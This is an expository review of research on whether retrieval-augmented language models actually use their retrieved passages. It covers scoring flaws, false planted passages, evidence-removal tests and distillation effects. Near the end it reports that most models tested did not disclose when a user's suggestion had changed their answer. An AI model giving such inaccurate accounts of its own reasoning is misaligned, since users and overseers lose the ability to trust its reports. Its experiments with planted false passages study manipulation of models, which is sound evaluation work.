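The detailed answers scored lower because a larger share of their claims lacked support. The model had probably used up the relevant facts in the passages and added others. The researchers say that short answers have an advantage because they contain fewer claims that could fail. This explanation is incomplete because the score is the share of claims that are supported, so extra claims wouldn't change the expected score if every claim had the same chance of support.

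The adjusted scores reverse the order, but they are hard to interpret. The instruction largely determined the length, so adjusting for length removes much of the effect the test was meant to measure. The detailed answers may still have contained more supported claims in total. A reader who wants a full explanation might reasonably prefer an answer with 13 supported claims out of 20 to one with two out of two, although the second scores higher.

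### A high score with no passages

In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote without retrieved passages had the highest faithfulness score, 0.978, because the scoring software, DeepEval, counted only contradictions against an answer. The paper defines faithfulness as the passages supporting every claim, which the score didn't measure.

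With no passages, every claim is neutral. The five-claim library answer would score 5/5 if the tool counted only contradictions as errors, and 0/5 if it required entailment. The model in the biomedical study had also been told to reply "Insufficient evidence in provided sources" when the documents didn't contain enough information. Such a reply makes no medical claim that a passage could contradict. The system without passages scored 0.287 for answer relevance, compared with 0.658 to 0.701 for the systems with retrieval, which suggests that it often declined to answer or didn't address the question.

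Counting only contradictions also makes the score less sensitive to bad retrieval, because an irrelevant passage rarely contradicts an answer. The biomedical study's five retrieval methods varied widely in precision, a measure of how relevant their passages were. Ordinary vector search scored 0.809 and a method that searched with several rewordings of the question scored 0.671, yet both had a faithfulness score of 0.897. The identical faithfulness scores may only reflect the way the tool counts, so they aren't strong further evidence that support doesn't depend on retrieval quality. GPT-4o-mini also both wrote and judged the answers in this study.

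Developers can detect this problem by scoring a few answers against an empty context or unrelated passages. A tool that measures entailment should give scores near zero. Replies that decline to answer need a separate rule because they may contain no claims, which would make the score zero divided by zero.

### When nearly every answer scores well

A support score can also be accurate but too uniform to be informative. In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied a system that answers questions from the Danish National Encyclopedia, which has about 240,000 articles. Three people rated 100 of its answers from 1 to 5. The average rating for support was 4.78, so most answers were at or near the top.

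This is called a ceiling effect, and it makes agreement between raters hard to measure. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement observed between raters, *D<sub>o</sub>*, with the disagreement expected by chance, *D<sub>e</sub>*:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Suppose two people each rate 100 answers, giving 95 of them a 5 and the rest a 4. If no answer gets a 4 from both, they agree on 90, but alpha is about -0.05. Chance alone would produce about as much agreement, because nearly every rating is a 5.

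In the encyclopedia study, alpha was 0.01 for support, compared with 0.50 for the relevance of the answers and 0.60 for the quality of the retrieved documents. Hussain and Nielbo attribute the low value to the ceiling and say, incorrectly, that even perfectly consistent raters would get a value near zero. If the two raters in the example had chosen the same five answers, alpha would be 1. The raters in the study agreed that most answers had good support, but apparently disagreed about which ones fell short.

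Some useful variation remained despite the ceiling. The average human rating for support had a Spearman correlation of 0.59 with the scores of an automated judge, Qwen3-32B. This is hard to reconcile with an alpha of 0.01, but alpha also falls when one rater is stricter than another, even if both rank the answers in the same order, which may explain the gap. The correlation was higher for relevance, at 0.78, where the ratings varied more.

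Support scores are also close to the maximum in other systems. In logs from the system behind *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, six pipelines had average support scores between 0.963 and 0.980. GPT-5.1 gave the maximum score to 126 of the 220 answers in the system's sample. Many differences in how completely or usefully those 126 answered the question would not appear in the support score.

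The encyclopedia system had high scores partly because it declined to answer whenever its search found nothing. Hussain and Nielbo compared five search methods on 1,000 real queries. Among the queries that got an answer, the methods' average support scores from Qwen3-32B ranged only from 4.76 to 4.87, but the simplest method found documents for 62.6% of queries and the most resource-intensive for 86.4%. The support scores alone therefore don't reflect the large difference in how many queries the methods answered.

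## Answers that follow false evidence

An answer that repeats a false passage can score as highly for support as one that repeats a correct passage. In May 2024, Google's search engine advised people to add glue to pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) points out that both answers were faithful to the retrieved pages, a joke in a forum thread and a satirical article.

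### Changing one statement in a passage

In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often a false passage makes a model abandon a correct answer. They took a question, its reference answer and a passage supporting that answer, then edited one statement so that the passage supported a wrong answer of the same type, without changing the other facts. In their made-up example, they changed the city where the Aster Institute was founded from Northbridge to Southbridge.

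Each model first answers every question without passages. Let *K* be the set of questions it answers correctly this way. The model then answers them again with the edited passage, and the misleading rate is the share on which it gives the planted answer:

$$\text{misleading rate} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q \in K} m_q$$

Here *m<sub>q</sub>* is 1 if the new answer to question *q* matches the planted answer and not the reference answer, and 0 otherwise. A model that answers 200 questions correctly and then switches to the planted answer on 30 of them has a misleading rate of 15%. Ordinary accuracy would mix those 30 errors with questions the model could never answer. The rate leaves out refusals and other wrong answers that a false passage causes, and it counts lucky guesses as correct closed-book answers.

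The models received one of two instructions. The strict instruction was to treat the documents as the "primary source of truth" and to answer even if the documents seemed mistaken. The soft instruction was to "prefer your own knowledge if the documents conflict with well-known facts".

In one case, the correct answer was *Tomb Raider*, an adventure game series. Llama-3-8B gave this answer without passages, and again with the original passage under both instructions. When the passage was edited to name *Uncharted*, another adventure game series, the model kept *Tomb Raider* under the soft instruction but switched to *Uncharted* under the strict one. Since only the passage had changed, the switch is clear evidence that the model used it. But a checker that compared both answers with the edited passage would mark the wrong answer, *Uncharted*, as supported and the correct one as unsupported.

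### Results from fifteen systems

Zhou and colleagues tested seven commercial models, four open models with seven to nine billion parameters, and four search agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. They replaced live search with prepared passages for three sets of factual questions: TriviaQA, HotpotQA and SearchQA. They also varied whether the answer came near the beginning, middle or end of the edited text.

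The strict instruction raised the misleading rate for every system, on every dataset and in every position. The average increase was 11.8 percentage points on TriviaQA, 13.5 on HotpotQA and 10.9 on SearchQA. On TriviaQA, with the answer near the beginning, the rates were:

| System | Strict instruction | Soft instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.1% | 6.6% |
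| Average of the seven commercial models | 20.3% | 8.6% |
| Average of the four open models | 34.5% | 22.9% |
| Average of the four search-trained agents | 47.7% | 36.9% |

The strict instruction predictably led to more planted answers, since a model that answers *Uncharted* under it is doing what it was told. But GPT-5.6 gave the planted answer to only about a fifth of these questions under the strict instruction, and still gave it to 7.9% when it was allowed to overrule the passage. The instruction therefore influenced, but didn't fully determine, which source the model followed.

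The search-trained agents often gave the planted answer even under the soft instruction. Training a model to rely on search results could have this effect, but the agents also differ from the other systems in ways besides training. The rates also cover different questions, because each system's rate includes only the questions it answered correctly without passages.

The strict instruction brought no compensating gain in accuracy when the passages were correct. Across the fifteen systems, average accuracy with the original passages differed by less than one percentage point between the two instructions on each dataset.

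False statements misled models most often when they were at the end of the text. Under the strict instruction on TriviaQA, the average misleading rate was 37.0% at the end, 31.4% at the beginning and 30.3% in the middle. In a paired test of two models on 300 questions each, also under the strict instruction, the rate was 10.9 and 9.6 points higher at the end than in the middle. The test did not establish a difference between the beginning and the middle.

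The main finding held in further checks. Annotators reviewed 1,000 edited passages and found that 88.1% met every criterion, including that they supported the planted answer and didn't reveal the correct one. Excluding the passages that failed widened the average gap between the strict and soft instructions from 12.3 to 12.8 points. Two rewordings of the instructions produced gaps of 7.8 to 11.6 points in two models. On medical exam questions, the strict instruction raised the rate for all fifteen systems in both English and Chinese. GPT-5.6's rate on the English questions, for example, was 21.4% under the strict instruction and 9.8% under the soft one.

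The prompt required a short answer without an explanation, so a model could not reply that the document named *Uncharted* but that the correct answer was probably *Tomb Raider*. Some answers counted as misled might have included such a warning in an ordinary conversation.

### More harmful replacement, but no clear gain in correction

A model that relies more on its documents might also correct more of its own mistakes. Zhou and colleagues tested this in a separate audit of 500 TriviaQA questions, using compressed versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. On questions each model had answered correctly without passages, they measured harmful replacement, which is the same as the misleading rate. On the remaining questions, they measured useful correction, the share the model answered correctly when given the unedited passage.

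| Model | Measure | Soft instruction | Strict instruction | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Harmful replacement | 50.5% | 64.5% | +14.0 (11.1 to 17.0) |
| Llama-3-8B | Useful correction | 72.4% | 70.4% | -2.1 (-5.1 to 1.0) |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmful replacement | 54.2% | 63.8% | +9.7 (6.8 to 12.6) |
| Qwen3-8B | Useful correction | 72.9% | 73.0% | +0.1 (-1.5 to 1.8) |

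The strict instruction clearly increased harmful replacement in both models. The intervals for useful correction include zero, so the audit establishes neither a gain nor a loss, but a gain of more than about two points is unlikely for these models. One probable reason is that the soft instruction let models overrule documents only on well-known facts. On questions they couldn't answer without the passage, they had little basis for rejecting it under either instruction.

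Subtracting one measure from the other would not give the net effect of the instruction, because the two measures cover different questions. The net effect also depends on how often real passages are false, which this audit did not measure, since every edited passage was false and every original one supported the correct answer.

The rates depend heavily on the setup. Under the strict instruction, Llama-3-8B averaged about 38% in the main TriviaQA test and 64.5% in the audit, where the other passages came from unrelated questions and so probably contained nothing to contradict the edit. The gap between instructions was similar in both tests, which makes it a more reliable finding than either rate.

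### When following the passages predicts a correct answer

As a simplified illustration, suppose answers that follow the passages are right with probability *e*, and all other answers are right with probability *p*. Following the passages then predicts correctness only when *e* is greater than *p*.

Suppose a model follows its passages on half of 100 questions. In one case, most of the passages are correct, so *e* is 0.9 and *p* is 0.6. In the other, many passages are false and the model's memory is good, so *e* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.8.

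| Case | Correct when following | Correct otherwise | Correlation between following and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 0.9, *p* = 0.6 | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 0.35 |
| *e* = 0.5, *p* = 0.8 | 25 of 50 | 40 of 50 | -0.31 |
| Both sets of questions combined | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0 |

When a model follows its passages exactly half the time, the Spearman correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{e-p}{2\sqrt{c(1-c)}}, \qquad c = \frac{e+p}{2}$$

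where *c* is the overall share of correct answers. The model follows its passages equally often in both cases, yet the correlation changes sign. Combining the two sets reduces it to zero, even though half the answers still follow the passages. A mixture of good and bad passages can therefore hide a real relationship, although the correlation in the 2021 experiment was still only 0.13 on questions with correct retrievals.

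Following retrieved passages can correlate with lower accuracy even when it helps a model answer correctly. Suppose a model answers 50 easy questions from memory and gets 95% right. On 50 hard questions, it follows its passages and gets 80% right, where memory alone would have given 20%. The model is less accurate on the questions where it follows its passages, but following them raised the number of correct answers to those questions from 10 to 40. To decide which source is better, researchers need to compare both on the same questions.

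Pham and Tran analyse this choice mathematically. They give a system +1 for a correct answer, -1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Let π be the share of correct passages among those that give an answer. A system whose rule for choosing between sources doesn't take π into account has an average score of

$$S(\pi) = \pi S(1) + (1-\pi)S(0)$$

where *S*(1) is its average score when every passage is correct and *S*(0) when every passage is false. This is a straight line between the two. A system that always follows its passages scores 2π - 1. One that always answers from memory, with accuracy *m*, scores 2*m* - 1, so following is better when π is greater than *m*. If 90% of passages are correct and memory is right 60% of the time, following scores 0.8 and memory 0.2. If the figures are 50% and 80%, following scores 0 and memory 0.6. No single fixed rule is best in both situations.

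The GRACE benchmark pairs each question with correct, missing or false facts from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. With a Qwen model, methods that mainly followed the supplied facts scored 64 to 72 on a scale from -100 to 100 when the facts were correct, and -57 to -74 when they were false. Methods that relied more on the model's memory lost less from false facts but gained less from correct ones.

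One remedy, AdaCAD, gives the passages more weight when they disagree strongly with the model's memory, which it measures by comparing the model's predictions with and without the passages. Pham and Tran found that the disagreement was about equally large whether the model's own answer was right or wrong, so its size did not indicate which source to trust. On questions that Llama answered correctly from memory but for which the supplied facts were false, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 19.9% for an ordinary prompt. With correct facts, it scored higher than any other method they tested.

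Their own system estimates how reliable each recalled fact is and lets the developer set π. When half of the contexts were correct, it beat the best fixed method by 21.3 points with Qwen and 4.4 with Llama, but this advantage disappeared when nearly all contexts were correct. This is good evidence that π matters, but developers often don't know its value. The system was also much less useful when the model's memory was poor. On questions about housing law, where Qwen alone was wrong 60% of the time, it scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary prompt.

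### Two earlier benchmarks that score the same behaviour differently

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) edited the answers inside documents for 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, recent news and sports records. When GPT-4o answered correctly without the document and the document was wrong, it gave the document's answer 60.8% of the time. Claude Opus did so 31.3% of the time. Both models followed the document in about 90% of cases when only the document was correct, so Claude's greater resistance to false documents did not come from ignoring documents in general.

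The models were less likely to follow a document when its error was large or when they had assigned a high probability to their original answer. Both tendencies help, but small errors remain a serious weakness, because a slightly wrong drug dose can still hurt a patient and is harder to notice than an absurd one.

GPT-4o's 60.8% in ClashEval can't be compared directly with GPT-5.6's much lower rates in RAG-Stress, because the instructions and questions differed. Many ClashEval questions concern obscure facts, and *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that models are more likely to resist a document that contradicts a famous fact, such as who directed *The Dark Knight*. Part of the difference may therefore be due to easier questions in RAG-Stress.

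*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) gives credit for answers that agree with a false passage. About 1,000 of its 4,900 problems include a passage that contradicts common knowledge, for example by claiming that wood is magnetic, and the prompt tells models to use only the supplied information. A model that rejects a false passage can therefore lose points on FaithEval and gain points on ClashEval. The two benchmarks test different abilities, so a high score on one is not a good reason to expect a high score on the other.

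FaithEval also includes passages from which a language model removed the evidence for the answer. The models were instructed to respond "unknown" when a passage didn't contain the answer. The 18 models scored between 13.6 and 68.4 percentage points lower on these passages than on the originals. Phi-3-medium had the largest drop, from 75.8% correct to 7.4%.

### Relevant passages that are incomplete

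A passage can be true and on the right subject but still leave out information the model needs. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive, plausible answer. The sentence "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

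The definition of sufficiency does not require the information to be true. An edited passage in RAG-Stress can be sufficient even though it leads to the wrong answer. Truthful passages can also be insufficient. A system that only checks whether its passages are sufficient would therefore accept many false ones.

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label contexts as sufficient or insufficient, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 test examples. They found that supplying documents made models less likely to decline to answer. The share of questions declined fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some of this drop was desirable, because many documents contained the answer. But the models often gave wrong answers when the context was insufficient.

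Always declining to answer when the context is insufficient would be too cautious, because leading models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes the model remembered the answer or guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question. In other cases, the passage supplied one fact and the model supplied another. For example, one question asked about the television role of an actress who had starred in a particular film. The context listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the model had to already know the role. A checker would probably mark such an answer as unsupported, although it was correct and the passage had helped.

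Joren and colleagues decided when a model should answer by combining a sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of whether its answer was correct. Among the questions that several models answered with this method, the share answered correctly rose by 2% to 10%. The gain was largest on HotpotQA. On another dataset, adding the label gave one model no gain over using its confidence alone.

### Obeying documents or weighing them

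Researchers disagree about what a model should do when its documents conflict with its memory. One view is that it should follow the documents. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) says a faithful model should answer when the context contains enough evidence and decline otherwise. Under this standard, a correct answer without enough evidence counts as a possible sign that the model relied on memory rather than as a success.

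There are good reasons to want models to follow their documents. Documents let readers check an answer, and they can hold recent or private information that training data lacks, such as a company's current holiday policy. On ClashEval's news questions, GPT-4o was right 8.8% of the time without the article and 97.1% of the time with a correct one, so a model that often overruled its documents would be a poor choice for answering questions about the news.

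The main objection to making a model follow its retrieved documents is that it passes their errors on to the reader. This also makes it easier for someone to spread a false answer by planting it on a web page. Methods that make models follow the documents more closely can also increase other kinds of error. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) reports that one such method reduced the type of error it targeted by 8.6% on average but increased misinterpretations of the context by up to 12.8%.

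Wu and colleagues argue instead that a model should weigh its documents against what it learned in training. They tested a simple method that compares the probability the model gives its answer with the document to the probability it gives its answer without it. The method adjusts for the fact that answers with a document usually get higher probabilities, then keeps the answer that ranks higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also raised the rate at which the model wrongly kept its own answer when the document was correct, from 2.1% to 8.5%.

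Instructions can help too. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) told Gemini 2.5 Flash to use its context unless the context contradicted established facts. Accuracy on altered passages rose from 63.0% to 73.5%. It reached 78.1% with a longer procedure that made the model state both answers and examine the conflict between them.

Gemini scored only 44.7% on this test without any passages, so the altered passages must often have helped. The results therefore do not measure only resistance to false evidence. Gemini also wrote the alterations, which may have affected how it responded to them. Chen and colleagues found a much larger problem. When they inserted common misconceptions into the context, a standard retrieval-augmented system answered only 15.0% of questions correctly. They describe this as a worst case, not a sample of ordinary search results.

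Some of the disagreement disappears once the user's request is clear. *When Context Misleads* (2026) separates a truth mode, in which the model should correct misleading context, from a strict mode, in which the user explicitly asks it to follow the supplied text. If someone asks what notice period a contract requires, the right answer is the period written in the contract, even if the lawyer who wrote it made a mistake. But it is wrong to repeat a retrieved joke about glue when someone asks how to stop cheese from sliding off a pizza.

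Many requests don't specify a mode, though. For these, it makes sense for the model to report the conflict, at least when the documents may be unreliable. Pham and Tran have their model write down the information in the context, the information from its training, and how the two relate before it answers, so readers can see when the two conflict.

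## Comparing answers with no evidence, retrieved evidence and ideal evidence

Researchers measure how much a model gains from the passages it is given by asking it the same questions with different evidence or with none. The 2021 experiment compared only retrieved paragraphs and random ones. Later experiments added other inputs, including the best evidence available, which helps to distinguish a failed search from a failure to use what the search found.

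### Four sets of documents for each question

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, took 271 questions from ELI5, the Reddit dataset used in 2021. For each question they put together four sets of documents, each with three or four extracts of about 100 words:

- extracts that people had gathered with the search engine Bing to answer the question
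- extracts that WebGPT had found, a model with 175 billion parameters trained to search the web and write long answers
- the best-matching extracts from an automatic Bing search
- extracts that WebGPT had found for a different question, which served as random documents

In a manual check of 20 questions, WebGPT's extracts contained enough information to answer 85% of them, compared with 50% for the extracts people had gathered and 45% for the automatic search.

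GPT-3.5 and Alpaca, an open model with seven billion parameters, answered the questions with each set of documents and with none. WebGPT was not public, so the team used its published answers. For 100 of the questions, three annotators labelled each sentence as supported, partially supported or not supported, and the team used the majority label. They checked sentences written without documents against WebGPT's extracts.

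| Model | Documents supplied | Supported | Partially | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | WebGPT's | 95% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 | WebGPT's | 85% | 4% | 11% |
| Alpaca | WebGPT's | 61% | 7% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5 | gathered by people | 73% | 7% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 | none | 22% | 8% | 70% |
| Alpaca | none | 23% | 6% | 71% |

Without documents, 22% of GPT-3.5's sentences agreed with WebGPT's extracts. When GPT-3.5 was given the extracts, 85% did. In 2021, supplying the retrieved passages had raised word overlap by only 1.1 points.

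When the models were given documents, the prompt also told them to use information from those documents. The random documents control for this instruction. According to an automatic checker, WebGPT's extracts supported 73.5% of GPT-3.5's sentences when the model had those extracts, 33.5% when it had random documents and 34.0% when it had none. The instruction therefore doesn't explain the difference.

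GPT-3.5's answers averaged 219 words without documents, 185 with WebGPT's extracts and 183 with random documents. Random documents shortened the answers about as much as WebGPT's extracts did, so shorter answers alone don't show that the model was using the evidence.

Chen and colleagues attribute the different result in 2021 to training documents that were rarely relevant and to overlap between training and test questions, much as Krishna and colleagues did. WebGPT's results favour the first explanation. The model was also trained on ELI5 questions, but with relevant documents in its input, and its answers had the highest support of the three models.

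In a further test, GPT-4 often declined to answer when given random documents. Its answers averaged 37 words with random documents and 480 with none. Random documents are therefore a poor substitute for no documents when testing models that decline to answer if the evidence is irrelevant. The study also didn't measure whether the documents made the answers more correct.

### The recovered share

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, compares the correctness of answers under four conditions:

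- no evidence: the model sees only the question
- full context: it also sees a long text with the evidence somewhere inside
- retrieved evidence: it sees the parts of that text that a search selects
- isolated evidence: it sees only the passages marked in the dataset as supporting the answer

The recovered share is the fraction of the possible gain from evidence that a model achieves under a more realistic condition:

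$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{S_c - S_{no}}{S_{oracle} - S_{no}}$$

Here *S<sub>c</sub>* is the score with full context or retrieved evidence, *S<sub>no</sub>* the score with no evidence and *S<sub>oracle</sub>* the score with isolated evidence. Suppose two systems both score 0.60 with retrieved evidence and 0.80 with isolated evidence. One scores 0.10 with no evidence, and the other scores 0.50:

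| | No evidence | Retrieved evidence | Isolated evidence | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50/0.70 = 0.71 |
| System B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.10/0.30 = 0.33 |

Retrieved evidence adds 0.50 to System A's score but only 0.10 to System B's, because System B could already answer many of the questions without it. Ordinary accuracy would not show this difference, since it is the same for both systems.

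The formula is valid only if *S<sub>oracle</sub>* is greater than *S<sub>no</sub>*. Otherwise, ideal evidence does not improve the score, and the result can be absurd. If a model scores 0.70 with no evidence, 0.60 with ideal evidence and 0.50 with retrieved evidence, the formula gives -0.20/-0.10, or 2, although the retrieved evidence made the answers worse.

Xia tested five open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on 900 questions: 200 synthetic, 200 from HotpotQA and 500 from 2WikiMultiHopQA, which also requires combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Each model answered every question under all four conditions, for a total of 18,000 predictions. The score was word-level F1 against the reference answer. For the retrieved condition, a keyword search on the question returned three chunks of text.

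The recovered shares were:

| Model | Synthetic, full | Synthetic, retrieved | HotpotQA, full | HotpotQA, retrieved | 2Wiki, full | 2Wiki, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.583 | 0.981 | 0.906 | 0.639 | 0.610 | 0.381 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.535 | 0.994 | 0.787 | 0.557 | 0.534 | 0.367 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.515 | 0.842 | 0.719 | 0.536 | 0.369 | 0.215 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.760 | 0.938 | 0.742 | 0.568 | 0.371 | 0.254 |
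| Mistral-Small3.1-24B | 0.625 | 0.996 | 0.809 | 0.539 | 0.596 | 0.308 |

Every model recovered more from retrieved evidence than from full context on the synthetic questions, but the reverse was true on the Wikipedia questions. The simple search probably missed some of the passages needed for the Wikipedia questions. When Xia replaced it with a vector search that returned 16 chunks, Qwen2.5's share on HotpotQA rose from 0.639 to 0.736, still below its 0.906 with the full context.

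The comparison with no evidence matters on HotpotQA because the models could answer some questions from memory. Qwen2.5 scored 0.241 with no evidence and 0.590 with retrieved evidence, so it could reach about two-fifths of the second score without any passages. On the synthetic questions, it scored zero with no evidence.

The full-context results on the synthetic questions need more checking. In a larger test with 3,200 synthetic questions, Qwen2.5's recovered share fell from 0.999 for texts of about 4,000 tokens to 0.599 at 8,000, 0.301 at 16,000 and 0.163 at 32,000. In the longest texts, it recovered everything when the evidence was in the last tenth of the text, a share of 0.431 when the evidence was in the tenth before that, and almost nothing when it was earlier.

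Xia interprets this as difficulty using evidence inside long texts. But the figures are also very close to what we would expect if the model received only roughly the last 5,000 tokens of each text. Xia set the input limit to 32,768 tokens, which should have prevented this, at least for the texts of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. If the software cut the texts anyway, that could explain much of the difference between the synthetic questions and HotpotQA.

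The recovered share also leaves out some questions, because Xia calculates it for groups of similar questions, limits each result to between 0 and 1, and averages only the groups that meet the validity condition. On HotpotQA, 9 or 10 of the 38 groups failed this condition for each of the first three models in the table. All of these groups contained questions that compare two things, which the models answered at least as well with no evidence. The plain scores, which include every question, were also higher with full context on HotpotQA, so leaving out these groups didn't cause that result.

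A model can score higher with retrieved evidence than with isolated evidence. On the synthetic questions, Qwen2.5 scored 0.975 with retrieved evidence and 0.903 with isolated evidence. A model that scores poorly with isolated evidence can also have a high recovered share, because it has less to recover. The share is therefore more useful for comparing conditions within one model than for ranking models.

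### Changing the evidence inside a document

When a model already knows the answer, supplying correct evidence can't show whether it would follow different evidence. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, test this by altering documents in four ways:

| Altered version | What changes | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased | the wording of the evidence | the original answer |
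| Padded | the document gains unrelated paragraphs from another paper | the original answer |
| Evidence removed | the passages needed for the answer disappear | decline to answer |
| Evidence changed | a fact changes, such as a gain of 4.2 points becoming 2.4 | the new answer |

In the last version, they also update other mentions of the fact so that the document doesn't contradict itself. The questions ask what a scientific paper reports, and the prompt tells the model to use only the supplied document, so the model is right to follow the change. The misleading rate in *RAG-Stress*, by contrast, counts following a change as an error.

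Xu and colleagues used these documents to study on-policy distillation, in which a small student model writes its own answers and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of a larger teacher model. The main student was Qwen3-4B, and its teacher had 30 billion parameters. The main dataset was QASPER, which has 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers on language processing.

They define bypass as the share of correctly answered questions for which the model keeps its original answer after the evidence changes. The last column below shows results for their training method, which pairs each question with two documents that support different answers.

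| Measure | Before training | Standard distillation | Paired documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original document | 49.0% | 52.4% | 51.9% |
| Correct on the paraphrased document | 48.7% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Correct after the evidence changed | 44.5% | 39.2% | 42.7% |
| Bypass | 20.1% | 35.8% | 25.9% |
| Declined after the evidence was removed | 22.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |
| Claims supported by the document | 69.8% | 57.0% | 65.4% |

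Standard distillation raised the student's score by 3.4 points on the original documents but lowered it by 5.3 points on changed documents. Testing only on the original documents would therefore have missed that the student had become worse at responding to evidence. Most of the gain also remained after padding, so the student had not simply become more sensitive to any alteration.

The bypass rates before and after training cover different questions, because each includes only the questions the student answered correctly at that stage. Multiplying each rate by the share of correct answers converts both to shares of all questions. By this measure, the student kept its original answer on about 10% of questions before training and about 19% afterwards.

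Memory probably explains much of the increase. Xu and colleagues sorted the questions by how strongly the untrained student favoured the original answer when it had no document. Training raised bypass by 5 points in the quarter of questions with the weakest preference and by 20 points in the quarter with the strongest.

A model can give better answers without responding less to evidence. When the teacher also saw the exact passage that determined the answer, a hint the student never saw in training or testing, the student's accuracy rose to 60.6% on original documents and 52.6% on changed ones. Bypass fell to 14.8%, and the share of supported claims rose to 76.0%.

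The researchers compared standard distillation with eight variations. Across all nine versions, the correlation between accuracy on the original documents and accuracy on the changed ones was about 0.78, but it fell to about 0.33 without the two versions that gave the teacher hints about the evidence. The conflict between accuracy and response to evidence therefore depends on the training method. The student models had only 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger models.

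Training on paired documents recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy lost on changed documents, but the student was still slightly less accurate on them than before any training. A simpler version, which added the changed documents to standard distillation without rewarding the right answer over its alternative, cut the bypass rate to 27.2% but left accuracy on changed documents at 38.5%. The student kept fewer of its old answers without giving more of the correct new ones, so a low bypass rate alone doesn't show that a model used the new evidence correctly.

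Even before training, the student declined to answer only 22% of the time when the evidence was missing. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in fact-checking. The models judge whether a document supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information to decide, and they cite the sentences behind the verdict. The researchers delete those sentences, ask again and repeat.

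In one example, a small Llama model judged that a document supported the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After the researchers deleted the sentence it had cited, the model gave the same verdict and cited another sentence that didn't support the claim. A model can legitimately keep its verdict after one deletion, because documents often contain the same evidence twice, but keeping it after several deletions is a stronger sign that the model is relying on memory.

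### Asking the model where its answer came from

A user could ask the model whether its answer came from the document or from memory, instead of altering documents. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Context or Knowledge* with four open models and 155 simple facts, such as the capital of France. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a question and then reported its source as "context" or "knowledge".

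The models were told to follow a relevant document even if it contradicted what they knew. After reading that the capital of France is Tokyo, they were expected to answer "Tokyo" and report "context" as the source. After an irrelevant sentence, they were expected to answer "Paris" and report "knowledge". Both the answer and the reported source were as expected in 92% to 100% of runs, except that one model's rate was only 81% to 82% with irrelevant facts, mostly because it refused to answer.

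These high rates don't show that the reports are accurate in general. When the document said that the capital of France is Paris, the researchers expected the report "context", but the models also answered "Paris" when the document was irrelevant. The document probably made no difference to the answer, so a report of "context" may mean only that the document contained the answer. The main experiments also kept only the runs that matched expectations, because they were meant to show how models produce the reports.

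Afendulev and colleagues edited the intermediate results that a model stores for each token it reads or writes. Removing or replacing the document's stored results after the model had answered never changed the model's report. The researchers then took the stored results for the question and answer from another run with the same question and answer but a different document. Copying these into the model changed its report every time, even though its own document stayed the same.

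The report therefore depends on information that the model stored while answering, not on rereading the document. But the researchers could not tell whether this information records that a relevant document was present or that the document determined the answer.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, check models' reports against a test of actual influence. They ask a question along with a user's suggested answer, then ask it four more times without the suggestion. The suggestion counts as influential if the model gives the suggested answer at first but at most once in the four repeats. It counts as not influential if the model gives that answer in at least three of the repeats or didn't give it at first.

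The models were scored on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influential suggestions that a model credits and the share of other suggestions that it correctly leaves uncredited. A model that always credits the suggestion, never credits it or guesses at random would score 0.50. Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. GPT-5.5 scored 0.66 because it credited 55% of influential suggestions and left 77% of the others uncredited. Nine of the models credited only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions, so they usually didn't disclose that the user had changed their answer.

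These figures cover only user suggestions, and models may report their use of retrieved passages more or less accurately. The researchers also trained four small open models on reports corrected to match the measured influence of suggestions, retrieved passages and other inputs. This training raised the models' balanced accuracy on test questions from between 0.49 and 0.80 to between 0.85 and 0.90. Most of the remaining errors came from confusing agreement with influence, the same ambiguity as in the Paris example.

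### Averages and individual sentences

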